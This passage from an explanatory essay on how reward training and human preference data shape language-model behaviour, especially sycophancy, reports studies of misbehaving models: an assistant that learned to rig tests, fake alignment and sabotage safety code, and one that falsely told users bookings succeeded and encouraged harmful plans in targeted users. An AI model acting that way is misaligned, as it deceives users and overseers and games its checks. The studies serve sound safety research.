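At a beta of 1, the gentle mention is the most likely reply after training, even though the blunt correction has twice the reward. An assistant that always corrected the plan bluntly would get a reward of 2 minus a penalty of log(1 / 0.10), or 2.30. Its total of −0.30 would be worse than the 0.5 it had before training, whereas the mixture in the table has a total of 0.77. Halving beta halves the penalty for any given mixture, which makes the blunt correction by far the most likely reply.

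The starting probabilities remain in the formula however long training runs. A second assistant that starts with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and receives the same rewards at a beta of 1 still praises the plan 74 per cent of the time after training. Only differences between rewards matter, because any amount added equally to every reward cancels out when we divide by the sum.

Comparing papers requires checking how each defines beta. Some use it for the inverse quantity, so the exponent becomes beta times reward and a larger beta allows more movement. Even under the same definition, beta's effect in practice can differ between training methods. *Value Drifts* reports that a larger beta kept models closer to their starting point under PPO but let them move further under direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. We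 would not expect the DPO result from the formula alone, but the formula describes the best possible balance, which a limited number of updates may not reach. Some recent training also omits the penalty altogether.

### Why rare responses are hard to reward

A reply can earn a reward only if the software draws it. Suppose the best possible answer to the business plan has a probability of one in a million, and the software draws a batch of eight replies each time it uses the prompt. Each batch has about a 1 in 125,000 chance of including that answer. The chance that it has appeared after 100 batches is still below 0.1 per cent, and the software would need about 87,000 batches to have an even chance of drawing it at least once. If the answer did appear once, an update the size of the one above would raise its probability only from 1 in a million to about 1.16 in a million.

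The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal proof that methods of this kind make no progress if the starting model never produces a correct answer. Training can also lose correct answers that the model produces only occasionally, because most batches lack them while updates from other prompts keep changing the same weights. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that this can happen and proposed keeping the model close to its original probabilities on the affected prompts.

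A model builds its replies from shared parts, which the calculation ignores by treating each reply as a separate item. If a solution has three steps, each with a probability of 0.01, the whole solution has a probability of one in a million. If rewards on easier problems raise the probability of each step to 0.5, the probability of the whole solution rises to 0.125, and the model will sample it often. A model might therefore learn a reply that it would almost never have produced at the start.

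### Does reward add behaviour or amplify it?

Since 2025, researchers have disputed how often that happens. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. Training with these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RLVR amplifies abilities the base model already has. They compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt will solve a problem within 256 attempts 92 per cent of the time, so pass@256 detects abilities that a single attempt would usually miss. On every benchmark, the trained models did better with one attempt, but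 the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, because a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. The researchers therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution contained correct reasoning. The base model also assigned high probability to solutions written by the trained model, but that analysis used only two problems. By contrast, a distilled model, which is trained on solutions written by a stronger model, beat its base model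 at every k, as we would expect if new solutions have to come from outside the model.

Amplification in this sense can still greatly change a response preference. If an assistant bluntly corrects flawed plans 1 per cent of the time and training raises that to 80 per cent, pass@256 hardly changes, but a user who asks once is far more likely to get a blunt correction.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a model could improve even when the reward carried no useful information. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4 per cent of a set of 500 mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers during training raised this by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding answers that matched a known wrong answer raised it by 24.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4.

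Much of the gain came from a habit the model already had. Before training, 65 per cent of its replies worked through the problem in Python code, although it could not run code. These replies were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, much more often than its replies in ordinary language. Under the uninformative rewards, the share of replies with code rose above 90 per cent. To test the connection, the researchers rewarded any reply that contained the word "python". Within 20 training steps, the model used code in more than 99 per cent of its replies, and its accuracy rose. Forcing its replies to open with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4 per cent without any training. The same opening reduced the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which lacked the habit, from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. Uninformative rewards rarely helped Llama models or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models.

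Training on random rewards tends to strengthen tokens that are already very likely, although random rewards should raise a token's probability as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a 20 per cent limit, a token with a probability of 0.1 can move between 0.08 and 0.12, so clipping restrains rises and falls alike. A token at 0.9 cannot fall below 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, so clipping does not restrain its rise. When the researchers switched clipping off, accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run. They offered clipping as a hypothesis in the first version of the paper and present it as the explanation in their February 2026 revision.

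Others suspect that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this area to such contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards activate memorised answers. Shao and colleagues' own results on a 2025 mathematics competition, written after the models' training data ended, fit this suspicion. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Contamination may not explain everything, however. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that its authors believe Qwen had not seen, and found that random rewards with clipping mainly changed how concentrated the model's probabilities were. On either account, training strengthened something that pretraining had left in the model, so a response preference can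 grow during reward training even though nobody rewarded it.

The evidence against pure amplification comes from tasks that the starting model fails even after many attempts. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used an artificial grammar and controlled what the model saw in pretraining. On the hardest problems, the pretrained model had no success in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved them within 16. The pretrained model already had the elementary steps and some weak chains of steps, and reward training assembled them into complete procedures, as in the three-step calculation above.

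Experiments disagree about how much a model must already know before reward training can teach it to combine skills in new ways. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used puzzles in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed every training puzzle that called for one pattern of division and addition or its longer variants, and a small Qwen model still learned to use the pattern. The base model could already write the pattern but very rarely did so for the right puzzles. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reward training produced new combinations only in models that had mastered the separate skills. In a model that had memorised complete solutions, it only made those solutions more frequent. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a stricter condition: reward training helped models progress from two-part problems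 to problems with three to five parts only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Models that knew the separate skills but had never seen them combined did not improve.

Later work also questions the falling pass@k scores. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, but the model stopped solving others, so the gains did not show in the total. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level, while training on problems the model usually solved could lower it. A model may still be able to solve a problem it has failed eight times. If its chance of success is 5 per cent per attempt, it fails all eight 66 per cent of the time.

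Two further studies favour amplification, but their results on this measure differ. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reward training of Qwen3-14B raised single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, trained the small model OLMo-2-1B and saw single-attempt accuracy rise from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They take the high coverage as proof that the model already had the knowledge. That is convincing for the 94.5 per cent of problems it solved before training, but the rise to 96.9 per cent does not fit the claim that training adds nothing.

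The controlled experiments show that reward can do more than reweight complete solutions the model could already produce, and *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in its review of the evidence. The evidence is consistent with a weaker view, that the starting model has to supply the parts and occasionally succeed on something easier. For most response preferences, though, reward probably amplifies what the model already does. An assistant can already praise, hint and criticise, so reward mainly changes how often it does each.

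### Following values through the stages of training

*Value Drifts*, which traced most of a model's positions to fine-tuning on example conversations, also measured when those positions formed. The researchers put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and the death penalty, to copies of Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models saved during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. When they fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training steps. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, while the probability of a supporting answer rose by 0.15.

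The two datasets differ in the same way. About 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, many of them refusals, while 67 per cent of those in Alpaca expressed support. The models picked up opinions from examples meant only to teach them to follow instructions.

Later preference training had little effect on positions because the preferred and rejected replies in popular datasets mostly took the same position and differed in style. The KL formula predicts this result because, if supporting and opposing replies earn the same reward on average, it multiplies the probabilities of both by the same factor, and the balance between them doesn't change. One exception was climate action, where two of the three methods substantially raised the probability of a supporting answer, by 0.20 and 0.27.

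To see what a clear signal would do, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write pairs of replies to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When the training data favoured support for immigration, DPO increased supporting answers by 0.53. When the data favoured opposition, which the model rarely expressed, DPO shifted the model only part of the way toward it. PPO hardly moved the model in either direction, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. Some of the difference between the methods may also come from the learning rate, which was 20 times as high in the DPO runs as in the PPO runs.

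A team at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern for safety in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026). The team applied the example-based stage of training to a Gemini model that had only been pretrained. Most of the safety-relevant properties they examined seemed to come from those two stages rather than later ones such as reinforcement learning. The team warns that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

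### How a narrow reward can have broad effects

The toy model has a separate score for each reply, so rewarding blunt criticism of business plans would change nothing else. In a network, the same weights contribute to replies on every subject, so an update that makes criticism of one plan more likely may also make criticism of poems or recipes more likely. Developers cannot tell from the reward alone how far the effect will spread.

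In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real training tasks where such cheating was possible. One trick was to end a test program early so that it reported success without testing anything. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that the training did not reward. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code for safety research.

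Ordinary fine-tuning can have the same kind of effect. Betley and colleagues (2025) showed that models trained on insecure code began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, argue that models learn general misconduct more easily than misconduct confined to one subject. The persona selection model is one explanation. A writer who cheats on tests is more likely to deceive people elsewhere, so an update that makes cheating more likely may also strengthen that character's other traits.

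An experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues supports this explanation. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. The reward was the same with and without this instruction, so the instruction must explain the difference. Ordinary safety training was less successful. It improved the model's behaviour in chat-like tests, but the misconduct persisted in tasks where the model acted on its own.

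## How do human judgments become reward, and what else do they teach?

Software can check a sum or run a program, but it can't judge a reply to a flawed business plan the same way, so developers ask people. Few raters can consistently decide whether a reply deserves six or seven out of ten, but most can say which of two replies they prefer. Developers therefore show a rater one prompt with two replies, record the choice, and repeat this many thousands of times. To turn the choices into a number for each reply, they usually use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

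### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each reply a score r and predicts the probability that a rater prefers reply y to reply z as

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

With equal scores, each reply wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. The odds that y wins are e raised to the difference in scores. Thurstone's model, which Mazeika and colleagues fitted to the choices of language models, is similar but uses a slightly different curve.

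During training, a reward model scores both replies in each comparison, and the formula converts the scores into a probability for the rater's choice. That probability is given the same logarithmic penalty as in text prediction. Suppose 100 raters compare praise for the business plan with a correction, and 60 prefer the praise. The average penalty is again lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed share, which is 0.6 for praise. The formula gives that probability when the score for praise exceeds the score for the correction by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

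The gap does not show why the raters disagreed. The network learns a gap of 0.41 whether 60 of them strongly prefer praise and 40 strongly prefer correction, or all 100 are nearly indifferent and lean slightly towards praise.

In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to an assistant. They trained it first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning on the scores of a reward model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar sequence for ChatGPT, except that the reward now combines many signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written specification, and whether users like it. The weights on these signals affect the final behaviour as much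 as the signals themselves.

### How a mild majority becomes a near-certain answer

Under the KL-penalised formula, training multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(reward / β). A reward gap of ln(1.5) therefore multiplies the odds of praise over correction by 1.5 to the power 1/β. If the assistant starts out equally likely to give either reply, training ends here:

| Beta | Final odds of praise | Share of replies that praise |
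|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

At a beta of 1, the assistant reproduces the raters' 60–40 split in favour of praise. At 0.1, it gives the correction about once in 59 replies, although 40 of the 100 raters wanted it. At that same beta, an assistant that began by praising one plan in ten would end up praising 86 per cent of them. If only 51 per cent of raters preferred praise, an assistant that began by praising half the plans would end up praising 60 per cent. The same arithmetic would favour correction if 60 raters had preferred it. Actual training may stop well short of these values.

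In reality, a reply can praise or correct in many ways, and the raters' majority varies from pair to pair. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that the effect of weak optimisation depends on the mean log-odds that raters choose a reply agreeing with the user's false belief over one correcting it, taken across all such pairs. If this mean is positive, a reward model that fits the raters exactly will score agreement higher on average, and training will make agreement more common.

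That mean can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose they choose the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is absurd. The nine pairs contribute log-odds of 0.41 each and the tenth contributes −4.60, so the mean is about −0.09 and the reward slightly favours correction. Stronger optimisation can change the result again, because the exponential then gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring replies, and a few flattering replies with exceptional scores can outweigh a better average for corrections. The size of the shift also depends on the initial bias, since training has very little agreement to amplify in a model that almost never agrees with a false claim.

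### Training on pairs directly

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a way to omit the separate reward model, in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They started from the same KL-penalised formula and solved it for the reward, which gives

reward = β × ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it disappears when we subtract one reply's reward from another's. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of the rater's choice in terms of the assistant's own probabilities:

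P(chosen over rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−βd)

Here d is ln(new / old) for the chosen reply minus ln(new / old) for the rejected one. Training adjusts the assistant's weights to raise this probability across all the comparisons. In the example, beta times d must reach 0.41 to match the 60 per cent majority, so if beta is 0.1, d must reach about 4.05. Since e to the power 4.05 is about 58, DPO produces the same odds as reinforcement learning would in the ideal case.

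DPO is now common in openly documented training, and people no longer supply most of the judgments in some of the datasets. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used for OLMo 3. For 125,000 pairs, the developers simply labeled the reply from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as chosen and the reply from a 0.6-billion-parameter version as rejected. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 selected the chosen and rejected replies from those generated by a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 were synthetic multi-turn conversations.

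### Thumbs and written principles

Users of a chat service usually see one reply and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so their ratings do not form pairs. Developers can turn these ratings into an additional reward signal, as OpenAI did, or use a method such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which raises the probability of replies marked good and lowers that of replies marked bad. The ratings cost nothing and come from the product's own users. But a user who asks for advice often cannot tell whether it is sound, and rates it before its effects appear.

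Developers can also replace the rater with a language model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used model judgments based on written principles to try to train a harmless assistant with less human labelling. Shapira and colleagues see such methods as a way to avoid inheriting raters' biases. The wording of the principles then influences the reward, as the raters' taste did before.

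Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this at Meta. They had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric favoured replies that validate the user's views, and the social harmony rubric favoured replies that leave a factual error alone. Each value also had an opposite rubric that prioritised the contrary quality. The team trained a copy of the small model Llama 3.2 3B on each rubric for 1,000 steps of GRPO. They then tested the models on more than 3,000 messages and measured inappropriate agreement, where a model goes along with a claim it should correct.

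Models trained with the value-promoting rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for the opposite rubrics and 37.9 per cent for a neutral judge. The difference between the paired rubrics grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95 at step 1,000, by which point the value-promoting rubric produced more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and with 20 randomly selected values the differences went in both directions. The result shows that a well-meant principle can accidentally reward agreement, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

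### Do people prefer flattery?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case that human judgments favour sycophancy. They found sycophancy in five AI assistants. In the human comparisons they examined, people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

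*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines advice about personal conduct, where there is often no fact to check. The 11 models tested, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases. When given statements about harmful actions, including lies and forgery, the models endorsed the action 47 per cent of the time.

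The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with either a sycophantic model or one that disapproved of their actions. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25 per cent more "in the right" and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not weaken its effect on their judgment.

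This is strong evidence that users like being told they are right, at least among American participants in a single session. The comparison has no neutral condition, so some of the difference may reflect dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that training for user satisfaction has probably already made models more flattering. Their experiments did not test this, because they did not train a model on the participants' ratings.

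Ratings of a whole conversation may also differ from the comparisons that developers train on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large sets of such comparisons. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, users of a public website voted on the replies, and in Community Alignment, annotators in five countries judged them. The researchers had a language model place each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, then compared the preferred replies with the rejected ones.

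| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the two replies differed, the more agreeable one won about 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in the third. The 59 per cent figure is close to the majority in the worked example, but it does not mean that raters reward agreement for its own sake. Often the user was right and the agreeable reply was the better answer. Agreeable replies may also have been clearer or more complete.

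The cases where the user was wrong are more informative, and the datasets diverge on them. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable reply's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while in Community Alignment it lost slightly more often than it won. The three groups of raters had different prompts and instructions, so the data cannot show which of these caused the divergence. But the results do rule out a uniform human preference for flattery that must appear in every dataset.

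### Does training on approval cause it?

A person's preference for flattering replies changes the assistant only if the reward reflects that preference and training then acts on it. Shapira and colleagues checked both steps using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on most questions, but the reward models wrongly favoured the endorsements on roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

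Next, they had an assistant write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy increased on questions where endorsement received a higher reward and decreased on the others. This experiment links the reward to sycophancy more directly than a survey of users can. It also shows that optimising a human-derived reward can reduce sycophancy, depending on the question.

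Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an assistant, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with repeated rounds of KTO. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users wanted support for a harmful plan, such as returning to drugs, and rated the assistant well if it encouraged them. The assistant had behaved almost faultlessly before training, but it began encouraging them within a few rounds. In another setting, a booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

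Because not all users would realistically reward such conduct, the researchers repeated the first setting with a mixed population. Even when only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to identify them from cues in their background information. It gave those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. The change would barely show in an average over all users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not detect it either.

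The before-and-after comparison establishes that training on this feedback caused this behaviour. But the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users approve of harm, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real users would.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

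OpenAI attributes the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable replies. For example, suppose the primary signal scores a reply that corrects the user 1 point above one that praises them, while the user ratings put the praising reply 2 points ahead. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the correcting reply leads by 0.4. With the same scores but weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the praising reply leads by 0.2.

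The user test before release didn't stop the update because it had the same bias as the new reward signal. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old model, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the new model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results.

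*gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still describes the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI's explanation is plausible and fits the experiments, but the company calls it an early assessment. It has not reported training the same update without the user ratings, a comparison that would show how much of the change they caused.

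### How much was there before preference training?

If people's approval were the main source of sycophancy, an assistant should show little of it before preference training and much more afterwards. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* using OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers released copies saved after each stage of training. In three tests, they measured whether a model abandoned a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when a user objected, how much it agreed with users' stated opinions, and how much it flattered users when giving personal advice.

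Most of the sycophancy was present before the preference stage. After fine-tuning on example answers alone, every model's sycophancy score was at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the others. In the opinion test, the base models sided with the user 71 to 72 per cent of the time, and fine-tuning on example answers raised this to between 80 and 92 per cent. In OLMo 3, the rate rose further, from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent, after the preference stage, during training with automatically checked rewards.

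Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They gave 13 models from five families multiple-choice questions, sometimes preceded by a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model shifted towards the suggested answer, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger described as unreliable. This deference to a claim in the prompt therefore comes from pretraining.

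The second behaviour is giving up an answer when a user questions it. When a user said only that the answer seemed wrong and asked whether the model was sure, the base models mostly kept their correct answers, but the released assistants gave up more than half of their low-confidence correct answers. In Tülu 3, this tendency was strongest after fine-tuning on examples and DPO reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every training stage. When the user instead suggested a specific wrong answer, the fine-tuned models switched to it on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly, and several did so almost regardless of their initial confidence.

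Blank and colleagues found a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3. They asked 1,000 general-knowledge questions that every model in the study could answer, and followed each with one of 11 challenges. The model abandoned the right answer 12 per cent of the time before DPO and 32 per cent afterwards. Yet only 11 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in to a false claim.

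The researchers traced most of the increase to the pairs that set a large Qwen model against a small one. The large model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the chosen replies from the rejected ones, so a model can pick up that difference even from replies to unrelated prompts. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6 per cent. Fine-tuning on only the chosen replies produced less than half of DPO's increase, which suggests that the contrast with the rejected replies matters.

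These studies agree on the direction of the effect when compared model by model. On Tülu 3, all three teams found that DPO made the model somewhat less likely to abandon a correct answer. On OLMo 3, both teams that tested it found that DPO made the model more likely to do so, though Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.3 points, from 60.5 to 63.8 per cent. Their test used up to four escalating objections, and the model already gave in most of the time before DPO, which may have left less room for an increase. Whether preference training adds sycophancy thus depends on the pairs it uses. The OLMo 3 result also shows that preference training can add sycophancy when no person has expressed a liking for flattery.

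The open models have between 3 and 8 billion weights and little or no training on ratings from real users, so we cannot use them to measure how much such ratings contributed to sycophancy in ChatGPT. Results from these models still weaken the claim that human approval is the main cause of sycophancy everywhere. The more defensible conclusion is that training on approval can cause or amplify sycophancy, but much of it often comes earlier, from pretraining and example answers.

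### Attempts at correction

If the reward favours agreement by a known amount, developers can subtract that amount. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement with false claims more common. In the business-plan example, the penalty equals the reward gap, 0.41, and returns the odds of praise to 1 to 1. It requires a detector that recognises when a reply endorses a false belief, and an assistant may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues have not yet tested their version in training, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a system selected the best of several replies.

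Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 suspicious preference pairs using a method that had worked for other unwanted behaviours, but this had only a weak effect on sycophancy. They conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the whole dataset. Changing which models wrote the replies had a much larger effect. Pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from many models produced less than half the increase in sycophancy that the full dataset did. The swapped labels gave the lowest rate, but they are hardly practical because they train the assistant to favour the replies of a far weaker model.

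Williams and colleagues tested two ways to keep an assistant from learning harmful behaviour from users who reward it. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the assistant's scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations before training worked somewhat better, but in some settings the assistant then learned subtler forms of manipulation.

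A correction can also succeed on its training objective without improving the behaviour it targets. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports this for a version of DPO that inferred preferences from human replies. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on pairs meant to make it endorse users' actions about as often as people do. The model learned to favour the chosen replies in training, but its sycophancy on open-ended advice did not improve. The researchers' own method, which builds pairs by simulating the views of the different people a decision affects, did significantly better on statements about harmful actions.

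Rewriting an AI judge's rubric had a modest effect in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment: the opposite rubrics ended only about one point below the neutral judge. The context an assistant receives mattered more. Putting a short profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, without changing their weights. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When the profile described someone else, the rate barely changed. OpenAI had also seen stored memories about a user worsen GPT-4o's sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Leaving out the profile when a user needs a factual correction may therefore help, whatever the assistant learned in training.

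The same tests show that a high rate of inappropriate agreement is not inevitable. Without a profile, the rates for the 14 models ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. The comparison does not show which training choices produced the low rates, because the companies differ in much more than how they treat sycophancy.

A model can seem less sycophantic after fine-tuning while giving the user's claim as much weight as before. Yao and colleagues point out that a model changes its answer only when the user's suggestion outweighs the model's lead for its original answer. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.80 and the suggested wrong one 0.10, its lead is ln(8), or 2.08. A suggestion worth 1.5 will not change that answer, but it would overturn a lead of 1. Fine-tuning multiplied these leads by about 2 to 20. Larger leads make a model switch less often, but they also make its wrong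 answers harder to correct. Among the released assistants, Qwen2.5 came closest to distinguishing small leads from large ones in conversation. It switched to the user's wrong answer almost every time when its lead was small, and about a quarter of the time when its lead was largest.

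## Can a system learn from reactions that nobody gave as feedback?

Even when people don't rate an assistant's answers, they may rephrase the question, complain, laugh, say thanks or leave. Researchers call these reactions implicit feedback when a system learns from them. A reaction can be implicit feedback even if the person meant it to influence the next answer. For example, "Make it shorter" is an instruction for the current conversation, but a developer who trains on it also changes how the system responds in later ones.

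### From a reaction to a training signal

Suppose the owner of the flawed business plan asks, "How much cash will I need in the first year?" The assistant accepts the plan's assumption that every customer pays a year in advance and answers $20,000. The owner then asks, "How much cash will I need if customers pay monthly?"

The training software first has to detect whether a follow-up message contains feedback. Developers usually prompt a language model to sort these messages into classes such as complaint, praise and new request, and the model makes many mistakes. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the follow-up messages in 109 conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of GPT-4o-mini. About 61 per cent of the messages that the model marked as feedback were also feedback according to the researchers, and the model detected only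 36 per cent of the feedback that they had identified.

Estimates of how common feedback is differ widely, even for WildChat alone. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a model classify 10,000 follow-up messages and counted 17 per cent as negative and 1 per cent as positive. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Meta also counted refinements of the original request, and found that about 36 per cent of follow-ups retry a request with feedback. In Liu and colleagues' small hand-labelled sample, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback.

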